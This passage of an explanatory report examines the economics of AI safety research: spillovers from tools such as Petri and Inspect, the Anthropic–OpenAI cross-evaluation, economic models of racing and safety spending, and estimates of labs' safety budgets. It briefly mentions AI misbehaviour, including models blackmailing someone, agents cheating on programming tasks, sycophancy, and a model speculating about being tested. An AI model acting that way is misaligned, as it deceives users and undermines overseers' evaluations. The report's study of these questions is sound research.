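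- For *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the researchers started from Petri's 181 instructions, removed 32 that didn't suit their purpose, and stopped the auditor from going back to try a different approach.
- *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that giving the auditor a codebase to work with sometimes reduced the amount of bad behaviour it drew out. Giving it records of the model's earlier behaviour had no convincing benefit.

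These papers are good evidence of use. They also give Petri's developers free information about its weaknesses, so some of the benefit flows back.

It is harder to establish whether rival labs use Petri. Anthropic's announcements list the UK institute, Anthropic's own research fellows and scholars from MATS (a training programme for safety researchers) as users, but no competing developer. A competitor could use Petri without telling anyone. Petri's publicly known spillovers have gone to researchers and a government, whose work may in turn make many companies' models safer.

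Anthropic can also gain from Petri's popularity, because a company benefits when others adopt a test on which its products do well. When Petri launched, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5, although Sonnet's habit of speculating about whether it was being tested complicated the comparison. Anthropic lost some control over the test by giving it to a nonprofit, but expected the move to make the results more credible across the industry.

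### Circuit tracing and written principles

Circuit tracing is an interpretability method that maps the steps inside a model that lead to a particular answer. Anthropic described it in March 2025 and, in May, released code for using it on openly available models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 collection, released later that year, includes cross-layer transcoders, the component Anthropic's method uses to break a model's computations into readable pieces. This is a clearer case than Petri of one lab building on another's safety research.

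The collection's value to Google DeepMind is less clear, since the team behind it was already turning away from basic research on such tools. A rival can adopt a method, devote a lot of computing power to it, and still gain little.

Ideas are even harder to track between firms than code. Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022. In this method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and an AI's judgements replace some human judgements in later training. Trout cited it when arguing that companies have refined established safety methods that are still central to frontier systems.

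OpenAI also trains its models on written rules. Its method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about the rules before answering. Anthropic mentions the two methods side by side, but their similarity doesn't prove that OpenAI borrowed the idea. Two companies that both want chatbots to follow a policy could each decide independently to write the policy down and train on it, in which case there would be no spillover.

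Even if the idea spread, each company still has to write its own principles and find out whether they work. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme and at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, generated over 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often behaved very differently from one another, including models from the same company.

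### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could run its tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models, and OpenAI (2025) reports its own tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

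Anthropic's researchers found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as their own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, and every model except o3 was sometimes too eager to agree with users. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's, but did less well than o3 and o4-mini when users tried to talk them out of their safety rules. On questions designed to get models to make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time.

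Both companies said they had learned from the exercise. Bowman and colleagues wrote that it revealed limitations in Anthropic's models and helped them improve their tests. OpenAI mostly found support for its existing priorities, but it also encountered some unfamiliar scenarios, such as tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. It had already launched GPT-5 when the results came out, so some findings concerned models it was replacing.

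The tests didn't transfer perfectly between the companies. Anthropic had designed its software for Claude, and the models had to call other programs in a format that GPT-4o and o3 weren't used to. They made clear errors with that format in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also had to leave out o3-pro because its software could not run it, and it could not use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning.

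The exercise was closer to barter than to a spillover, since each company gave its own staff time in return for the other's help. The spillover came from publication, which let everyone else read the results for free. OpenAI thought more standard software would make future rounds easier. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's work because they take so much organising, and thought releasing tests openly was easier to scale.

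Cooperation on safety also did not end the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access over alleged misuse.

### Why labs share

A lab has a selfish reason to share its safety research if an accident at one company damages trust in all of them. Customers can easily see when one chatbot solves a problem that another can't, so a more capable model can win them over. Serious safety failures are rare, so it is hard to show that one model is less prone to them. A business that hears about a model blackmailing somebody might avoid AI altogether instead of switching to a competitor. This would encourage labs to keep their capability research private but share their safety research.

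Suppose an accident at a rival would cost a lab $500 million in lost business. If publishing a safety method would cut the yearly chance of such an accident from 4% to 2%, publishing it would be worth $10 million a year to the lab. The lab should publish unless it would earn more by keeping the method to itself. But it wouldn't bear all the harm that accidents do to other people, so it could still invest too little in finding such methods.

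The argument is weaker for everyday safety, which is easier to advertise. A company can show that its model answers a harmless medical question that a rival's model refuses, or that its agents cheat less often on programming tasks. Customers will pay for that, so a lab has a reason to keep the technique private. Customers have less reason to pay for a small reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe, since they would bear only a tiny part of the harm. Labs may therefore be more willing to share research on catastrophic risk than research on everyday safety. These claims rest on reasoning about how customers behave, not on measurements of how they respond to an accident at a competing lab.

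Publishing may also help labs recruit. *AI Exchange Platforms* (2025) notes that researchers at companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta aim to publish at academic conferences, so a lab that forbade publishing might struggle to hire them. This evidence is weak because it does not show how many would turn down a job for that reason, or how much more a secretive lab would have to pay them.

Finally, a lab that releases a tool can influence what outsiders study. Bowman and colleagues pointed out that no single team can explore all the possible test scenarios. When a lab gives its tools away, other people find new scenarios at their own expense, and they are more likely to work on questions the lab cares about. The Petri papers are an example. This influence is a private return to the lab, and it grows as more people use the tool.

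### Why labs withhold

Some safety research can also improve products or make models more capable. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post that collects accounts from people at the labs, suggests several commercial reasons to keep safety work private. A company might want a reputation as the only safe lab, or a head start if regulation becomes stricter. It might also hide a technique that is too expensive to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company's own models don't use it. Publishing a problem without a solution can also bring bad publicity.

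Security is sometimes a good reason to keep safety research secret. Publishing a working method for getting round a released model's safeguards would help criminals before the company could fix the weakness. Some researchers also worry that models will learn to misbehave from published descriptions of AI misbehaviour in their training data.

The most ordinary reason for not publishing safety work is that writing a good paper takes researchers away from work on the next model. Many useful improvements also seem too small or too specialised to be worth publishing. The post's author thinks ordinary reasons like these probably explain most unpublished safety work.

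There is good evidence that labs keep some safety research internal. Bowman and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote that companies do a significant fraction of alignment evaluation as internal research that they publish late or never. Their claim is more credible because they work in the field and it doesn't flatter their employer. But they didn't give a percentage or break down the reasons.

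The individual accounts in the closed-door post are less firm and sometimes seem to conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work is unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI publishes most of its research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Both could be right, since French-Owen was describing a large effort focused mainly on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and attacks on agents. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled pushback when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao acknowledged that his own freedom might be unusual.

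The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that staff had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found some evidence that companies published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. However, that decline covers AI research in general, and the embargo was not specific to safety.

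A senior Anthropic employee said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, but that it did not publish everything. Another researcher there later said that teams weigh how useful a result would be to others against the work of writing it up.

Unpublished research can still spread. A former OpenAI employee said breakthroughs tend to travel informally between people at nearby labs. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), a paper on how AI skills spread between companies, describes staff who change jobs as a major channel for technical knowledge. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The public description of the agreement doesn't mention sharing methods for making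 models safer. Counts of papers and downloads probably miss some of the research that spreads between firms, because informal conversations and private exchanges leave little public trace.

### What open release reveals about value

A company's decision to give away a safety tool doesn't show that the tool is very useful to others or that it is worth little to the company. In the invented examples below, a lab releases a tool when it gains more from sharing it than from keeping it to itself. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

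| | Value in the lab's own work | Extra profit from exclusive use | Gain from sharing, minus the cost of release | Value to other firms | Does the lab release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing tool | 50 | 2 | 3 | 100 | Yes |
| Minor test set | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Training method | 50 | 20 | 3 | 100 | No |

The lab can use the tools in its own work whether or not it shares them, so their value for that work does not affect the decision to share. Their value to other firms matters only where sharing brings the lab some benefit in return. The lab therefore releases both the auditing tool and the minor test set, although the auditing tool is worth a hundred times as much to other firms. We can infer from these releases only that the lab valued sharing each tool more than keeping it exclusive.

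Like the auditing tool, Petri is useful to the company that developed it. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so it didn't give away a tool it had no use for. It is unknown whether Petri is also very valuable to other firms. There is stronger evidence that Inspect substantially benefits others, because Apollo explained what it expected to save by using it.

A large spillover also doesn't prove underinvestment, as Tassey pointed out about research in general. The auditing tool brings the lab that invents it 53 in total, so the lab would develop it at any cost below 53, even though others gain 100. If it cost 80, no firm would build it alone, and there would be no adoption history to study.

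Histories of released tools also leave out inventions like the training method. The lab earns 70 by developing that method and keeping it secret, which may be plenty of reason to pay for the research. More research funding would not help the other firms in this case, because they would gain only if the lab had a reason to share the method.

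## What do economic models predict that AI firms will spend on safety?

Economists have started to model how AI firms decide what to spend on safety, but their predictions differ on whether competition raises or lowers that spending. This is mostly because the models make different assumptions about how safety affects a firm. Competing firms may spend more on safety than would be most profitable for their industry if it wins customers, but they spend less if it slows them down in a race. None of these models uses data on actual safety budgets, so the predictions depend on whether the assumptions are right.

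### One supplier and many customers

Tsoy modelled a company that supplies a language model to m competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agencies are willing to pay for a safer model. The decisions come in this order:

1. The supplier chooses how much safety training to give the model.
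2. Each customer negotiates its own fee with the supplier.
3. Each customer decides how much more safety training to do with its own data.
4. The customers compete for sales.

Tsoy measures safety training by the amount of data it uses. If the supplier's level is n and a customer adds k, that customer's model reaches a safety level of

k + n^ρ

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the supplier's data suit the customer's task. Before any spending n is 1, so the supplier's spending is proportional to n − 1.

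Each extra unit of data prevents fewer accidents than the last, so every customer has a target level beyond which more data would cost more than it saves. Each customer adds its own data to the supplier's until it reaches that target. As long as customers are still adding data, extra data from the supplier saves each of them the cost of producing it but doesn't make their models any safer.

The supplier's safety training saves money for all m customers, but the supplier pays for it before negotiations start. Each customer can threaten to do without the model, so the two sides split the customer's gain from using it. The supplier's share, φ, represents its bargaining power. The supplier therefore bears the whole cost of the training but gets only part of the savings. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

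With a flat subscription fee, the next unit of data earns the supplier m·φ·ρ·λ·n^(ρ−1), where λ is what a unit of data costs a customer (Bresnahan's λ meant something else). The supplier stops when these earnings fall to λp, its own cost per unit, which happens at

n = (m·φ·ρ·λ / λp)^(1/(1−ρ))

Removing φ from the formula gives the level that would be best for the supplier and customers together, because all of the savings then count.

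Suppose there are ten customers, φ and ρ are both 0.5, and a unit of data costs everyone 1. The supplier chooses a level of 2.5² = 6.25, while the best level is 5² = 25. The table also uses an invented target of 8 for each customer.

| | No spending by the supplier | Supplier's own choice | Best for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's level (n) | 1 | 6.25 | 25 |
| Supplier's spending | 0 | 5.25 | 24 |
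| Spending by all ten customers | 70 | 55 | 30 |
| Total spending | 70 | 60.25 | 54 |
| Supplier's gain from its own spending | 0 | 2.25 | −4 |
| Safety level of each customer's model | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The customers' models are equally safe in all three cases, but the supplier's caution wastes money because ten customers each repeat work that the supplier could have done once. The industry invests too little in shared safety work while spending more on safety in total than it needs to.

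The figure of 25 holds only if the customers' target is above 5, the square root of 25. With a lower target, customers would stop topping up before the supplier reached that level, and further work by the supplier would save them nothing.

In these formulas, the shortfall also grows as the supplier's work becomes more widely usable. The best level is (1/φ)^(1/(1−ρ)) times the supplier's choice. If φ is 0.5 and customers still top up, this multiple is 2.7 when ρ is 0.3, 4 when ρ is 0.5, and 5.7 when ρ is 0.6. This fits the broader argument that firms neglect general tools most, although ρ describes usefulness to the supplier's own customers, not to rival labs.

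The supplier's level also depends on the type of fee. A fee for each use raises a customer's cost per sale, so the customer loses business to competitors. Each dollar of these fees therefore reduces its profit by more than a dollar, so it agrees to pay less. When the similarity of the customers' products is 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1, charging by use lowers the supplier's level in the example from 6.25 to about 4.1.

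### Why customers may spend too much

A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can gain partly by taking business from other agencies. Each agency ignores its rivals' losses when it decides what to spend on safety, so together they spend more than would maximise their joint profits.

The size of this effect depends on whose gains are counted. Suppose there are ten customers with a product similarity of 0.5, and doubling the safety level halves the avoidable cost of accidents. Under Tsoy's formulas, the customers' target is then twice the level that would be most profitable for the industry. But consumers also gain when lower costs lead to lower prices. With their gain included, the target is only about 3% too high. If product similarity is 0.2 instead, the target is about 9% too low.

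Neither yardstick includes the harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy adds this harm in an extension, and it can raise or lower the best level of safety training. Training prevents some accidents, but it also makes the product cheaper to supply, so customers sell more of it, which leads to more of the accidents that training cannot prevent.

Customers tend to overspend, but each may aim for less safety when it has more competitors. With a similarity of 0.5 and a market of fixed size, going from two customers to ten lowers each one's target by about a third. Each customer then has a smaller business to protect, so it gains less from each accident it avoids.

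A supplier with enough customers will do so much safety training that the customers stop adding their own. In the example, this would take more than 32 customers if the target stayed at 8. From then on, how safe the models are depends on the supplier. It could do less or more safety training than would maximize the industry's profits, because bargaining reduces the supplier's reward for safety while competition increases what customers will pay for it.

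### Where the supplier model stops

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes that the supplier's reputation doesn't suffer when a customer's chatbot fails. That is doubtful for frontier labs, which seem to attract staff and customers through a reputation for responsible practices. Legal liability might matter less than it seems. Tsoy finds that if a court moved part of the customers' existing liability to the supplier, the supplier would charge higher fees and nobody's safety spending would change.

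The main model has a single supplier. In an appendix, Tsoy argues that competition between several suppliers would lower their fees without changing their safety spending. This seems to hold only if each supplier keeps the same number of customers. If two suppliers split ten customers equally, the formula would give each a safety level of about 1.56, compared with 6.25 for one supplier serving all ten. Together the two would spend 1.125 on safety, compared with 5.25 for the single supplier. They would also repeat each other's work, because suppliers in the appendix can't use each other's safety research.

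### Labs in a race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the firm in reaching AGI.

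In one economic model, dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

An invented race, much simpler than theirs, shows how this can happen. A lab's chance of winning is proportional to the share of its resources that it spends on speed. If it wins, the chance of a catastrophe equals that share, so a winner that spent 25% on speed has a 25% chance of causing one. The winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, and every lab loses 100 if there is one. The table shows what the labs do when none can gain by changing its own split.

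| Number of labs | Share spent on safety | Chance of a catastrophe | Each lab's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 71% | 29% | −14 |
| 10 | 69% | 31% | −24 |

A lab with nine rivals has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so it has a lot to gain from speed, and its own carelessness matters only in the unlikely case that it wins. A lab with one rival already has a one-in-two chance, so it has less to gain from speed and its carelessness is more likely to matter.

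With five labs, each expects to lose 14, but none wants to leave. If one did, the other four would keep racing, and the lab that left would expect to lose 27 with no chance of winning the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found a similar tipping point, a number of firms above which they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race.

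*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* argued that companies might cut their spending on responsible development until winning was barely worthwhile. The newer model's result is bleaker because companies can cut that spending even further.

The labs would all be better off if they could agree to slow down. If each of the three labs in the invented race spent only 10% on speed, it would still have a one-in-three chance of winning, but its expected gain would rise from 0 to 20. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that can convincingly commit to more safety should lead its competitors to slow down too.

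In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, more resources can make AGI safer, because each firm has enough to spend on both speed and safety. Above the critical number of firms, more resources increase the risk.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

A firm can also protect itself by delaying a release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms, each with an AI product that may be unsafe. A firm can release its product immediately, or test it privately for one period and then decide whether to release it. A release shows everybody whether the product is safe, and an unsafe product leaves the market after one period. If a rival joins later, the first firm keeps more than half of the market.

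The two products' risks can be related because AI companies use similar methods. If one product turns out to be unsafe, the other firm has reason to worry about its own product.

Two hypothetical cases illustrate this. In both, a safe product with no competitor earns 100 per period, an unsafe one costs its owner 500 in liability, and 20% of products are unsafe. An untested release therefore loses 20 on average in the first period (80 − 100), though later earnings may make up for the loss. If both firms release at once, they split the market and each bears half the usual liability.

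- In the first case, tests catch every unsafe product, the first firm keeps 80% of the market, and the two risks have a correlation of 0.5.
- In the second case, tests catch 85% of unsafe products, the first firm keeps only 55% of the market, and the two products are either both safe or both unsafe.

| Expected profit for one firm over both periods | Large head start, perfect tests | Small head start, imperfect tests |
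|---|---|---|
| Both firms wait | 44 | 26 |
| It releases and its rival waits | 46 | 24 |
| It waits and its rival releases | 22 | 36 |
| Both firms release | 34 | 30 |

In the first case, each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both release early and get 34 instead of the 44 they would have got by waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. In the second case, each firm does better to wait and let its rival find out whether the products are safe. Neither releases, and together they earn 52 instead of the 60 they would have earned if just one had released early.

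The model therefore predicts recklessness only in some cases. Firms are more likely to race when going first brings a large advantage, and more likely to hold back when their own tests are imprecise and they could learn a lot from a rival's experience.

Choi and colleagues also found that a firm with no competitors would be too cautious if it had to pay for all the harm it caused, because part of the benefit of a success would go to consumers instead of the firm. If consumers gain as much from a safe product as the firm earns, the firm releases its product at the best time for society when it pays for half of the harm.

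These results concern when firms release products. Neither firm chooses how much to spend on safety or how accurate its tests are. A better general-purpose evaluation tool would improve both firms' tests, but the model does not show who would pay to develop it.

### What labs do with extra safety

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also studied speed. In the model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to put into capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. Gan had to fix the safety share because the labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers, so they would otherwise move all the computing power used for that into safety. The model therefore can't predict safety budgets, but Gan used it to work out how labs would respond if somebody else improved their safety.

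In the main scenario, three racing labs each put half of their computing power into capability research. They pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they could agree to all use the same share for capability research, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 6%. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not a measurement. When Gan used 25% instead, the labs still went faster than they would under an agreement.

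Gan then raised the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. The labs responded by increasing capability research to take up the remaining 75%. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%, but the labs could lower it to 4% with the same safety share if they agreed on a pace.

Gan also modeled a 25% increase in the productivity of safety research, which is roughly what might happen if every lab received a useful new tool. If the labs kept the same speed, this would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63%. But the labs speed up, because greater safety makes speed less dangerous, so the chance falls only to 66% and about a quarter of the benefit is lost. For larger productivity gains, the loss is up to about a third.

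*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a different model, in which small advances in safety can fail to make AI safer. A company that is already fairly cautious may respond to a small advance by taking more risks, and only a large advance is certain to help. A company that already pushes performance as far as it can cannot take more risks in response, so any advance makes its AI safer.

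If labs respond like this, a safety tool's social return is smaller than its effect in tests would suggest, so the best amount to spend on it might also be lower. In Gan's main scenario, though, most of the benefit remains.

### When research leaks to rivals

The case for shared safety tools depends on rivals being able to use each other's research, but models of an AI race that include this are hard to find. In several models, firms don't choose how much safety research to do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms decide when to race and when to pause, while safety research advances at a fixed rate they don't control. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) leaves the choice of safety spending to companion work, and the formula it sketches links each player's safety only to that player's own investment.

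Information spreads between firms in two of the models. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm sees whether its rival's product was safe, but it cannot copy a method for making its own product safer. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish all their *capability* findings slow down, because no lab can get ahead of the others. Gan pointed out that publishing safety findings would have different effects, but did not model them. Trout's argument about spillovers has no formal model.

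The best available guide is therefore older work on research in general. In 1988, Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin published *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, about two firms that sell the same product. A firm's research lowers its own cost per unit by x dollars and its rival's by s·x dollars, where s is the share that leaks. The firms always compete for sales, but they can choose their research either separately or together. The amount each firm chooses is

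separately: x = (2 − s)·a / (4.5·g − (2 − s)(1 + s))

together: x = (1 + s)·a / (4.5·g − (1 + s)²)

Here a is the most that any buyer would pay minus the firms' original cost per unit, and g reflects how quickly research becomes more expensive. The formulas assume that the price falls by a dollar for each extra unit sold. They differ only in that the one for firms that work together has 1 + s in place of 2 − s. A larger number there means more research, so firms that work together do more research if s is above one half and less if it is below. The table uses a = 100 and g = 4.

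| Share of research that leaks | Firms choose separately | Firms choose together | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 5.9 | 14.3 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 26.1 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 13.2 | 43.3 |

If none of a firm's research leaks to its rival, the firm does research partly to take the rival's sales. Firms that plan their research together have no reason to do this, so they spend less than firms that act alone. If most of the research leaks, a firm that acts alone holds back because its work would make its rival a stronger competitor. Firms that plan together spend more because they count the benefit to both. They still do much less research than would be best for society, because they ignore what buyers gain from lower prices.

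For AI safety, the leak share probably depends on how much work a rival must do to refit a tool. Rivals can use evaluation software like Inspect almost unchanged, so it resembles the bottom row, and joint funding should increase the work done. A trained sparse autoencoder is closer to the top row because it is nearly useless on another lab's model. If labs agreed to plan that kind of research together, they could end up doing less of it. Nobody has measured the leak share for either kind of tool.

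The comparison also fails if an accident at one lab would hurt the others, because a lab then gains when its research helps a rival prevent one. Leaks to rivals would then be a reason to do more research on catastrophic risks. But the lab would gain even more if its rival paid for the research, so each might wait for the other to do it.

### Assumptions that change the result

The models differ most in what safety does for the firm that pays for it. In Tsoy's model, customers spend heavily on safety because accidents cost them money and a safer product helps them compete, whereas the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model see safety as a use of resources that slows them down. Real labs probably face both situations. If so, they would spend freely on reliability that customers notice and too little on preventing catastrophes. The papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI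 published between 2022 and 2024 roughly fit this pattern.

The predicted effect of a new lab depends on whether it adds resources and danger of its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, while in Gan's model each lab has its own computing power. If the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs, the share of computing power that each lab in Gan's model puts into capability research rises from 11% with two labs to 50% with three and 95% with four. If every new lab adds its own danger, existing labs may slow down when another joins. The overall risk still rose in each case that Gan calculated.

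A race also depends on how quickly labs can see what their rivals are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing a dangerous technology. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. If they find out slowly enough, a firm gains little by stopping first, and it can be rational for both to continue until disaster is certain. Safety budgets could pose the same problem, because a firm can hide its budget more easily than a decision to stop.

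## How much do AI firms spend on safety research, and is it too little?

Frontier labs disclose little about what they spend on safety, so most estimates rely on computing power, staff numbers or published papers. These estimates put safety's share at about 3% to 15%, depending on the measure. The figures alone don't show whether the labs spend too little, but two economists have tried to estimate what more spending would be worth.

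### Computing power

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work. In research led by AI agents, the share was 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety work.

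Anthropic calls these figures conservative. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company counted computing as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. If another 10% of the computing fell into this group, for example, counting it as safety work would raise the safety share from 6% to 16%. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the estimate also relies on "best-effort" labels.

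A single week may not be typical either. Suppose safety work uses 6 units of computing in a week when the whole research department uses 100. If a large training run then ends and the total falls to 60, the safety share rises from 6% to 10%, even though safety research has not increased.

Measuring safety investment by computing power also misses work that depends mainly on people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic cites this as a reason computing power is an imperfect measure. For example, a researcher might spend months designing a test that takes an hour to run.

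Even so, 6% of Anthropic's research computing is a lot of money. Citing the company's registration statement, Gan reports that its quarterly bill for computing and infrastructure quadrupled in a year, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The statement gives no separate figure for research, but if research made up between half and three quarters of the later bill, 6% would be about $170 million to $250 million a quarter. At that growth rate, a lab could quadruple its spending on safety computing in a year without giving safety a larger share.

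OpenAI once promised a much larger share. In 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team assigned this work. Within a year the team no longer existed and both leaders had left, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint.

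The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI already had. Suppose a company's computing power doubles every year, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth, and it sets aside 20 units each year. That is 20% of its computing power in the first year, 2.5% in the fourth, and about 5% of the four-year total.

### Staff

The same column gives a count of safety staff by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. The columnist had asked for the count because the labs would not provide numbers. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000.

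Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Its count could be too low, because this method misses people who don't describe their work in public. It could also be too high, because the firm looked at people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary research fellows, and people who had taken part in schemes that pay outsiders for finding security flaws.

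OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said Glass.ai's count of safety staff was too low, but none gave a better number. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work, and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 safety staff at the company "materially understates" the true number. This is plausible, since an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may not have "safety" in their job title. But even if the true total for the four labs were three times Glass.ai's count, it would be only about 10% of their staff.

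Staff numbers can also change quickly. In late 2026, Anthropic began moving more than 100 additional people to safety and security, which is almost as many as Glass.ai's entire count for the company, though some of them will protect Anthropic's own systems.

A small team can sometimes achieve a great deal. According to the column, DeepMind had about 4,000 people, and a core team of about a dozen did most of its Nobel-winning work on protein folding. By headcount, protein folding would have looked like a very low priority.

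### Papers

Counts of published papers give the highest shares for safety research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Ilan Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, dated between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to class 1,178 of them, or about 12%, as research on safety and reliability. The share was about 15% for the companies and 12% for the universities, assuming the two rows in their table of papers are separate groups, which is the only way the rows add up to 9,439.

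Their broad definition of safety covers policy research, technical work, and anything that makes a model more reliable, before or after its release. The total is hard to compare with Anthropic's 6%, which is based on a different definition and a different measure.

The companies published fewer papers than the universities but had much more influence, as measured by citations. To avoid counting joint papers several times, Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among institutions according to how many of its authors worked at each. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI in general and the universities 3,578. The companies' papers received 119,845 citations, or about 78 each, while the universities' papers received 78,858, or about 22 each. Google DeepMind had more citations than the top four universities combined.

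The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while academics had come to do almost all the work on ethics and bias. Only 4% of company papers dealt with a group of risks that arise once people use the products, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, and copyright. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise harm from its own products.

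However, the universities did little better, at 6%, even though they have no products to protect. Part of the reason may be that outside researchers can rarely see how people use a company's models. The count also relies on a keyword search of titles and abstracts, which will have missed some papers that used other terms.

If companies neglected general-purpose tools most, we might expect the opposite pattern. Methods for aligning and testing models are often useful to many developers, whereas a study of how one chatbot gives medical advice is much more specific. But published papers are a biased sample, because a company may study its own product's failures and keep the results to itself.

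In a newer count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) used a language model to judge from their titles whether 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety. Over time, the safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation for safety came mostly from its output around 2023.

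That conclusion is shaky. Commenters on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Finke had missed a separate Anthropic website where many of the company's alignment posts appear, and he agreed that a second version should include it. Google DeepMind's share looks low partly because the company publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models.

A more basic problem is that labs rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a lab has 100 projects, 10 of them about safety. If it publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the other 90, safety makes up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its research. A fall in safety's share of publications could mean only that the lab is publishing more of its other work.

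### Expert grades

Finke himself recommended the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) as a much better comparison. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. For the index, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

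The most relevant part of the index is "existential safety", which covers a company's technical safety research, support for outside safety researchers, strategy, and internal monitoring. Of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI got D+, Google DeepMind got D, and the other six failed. The index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

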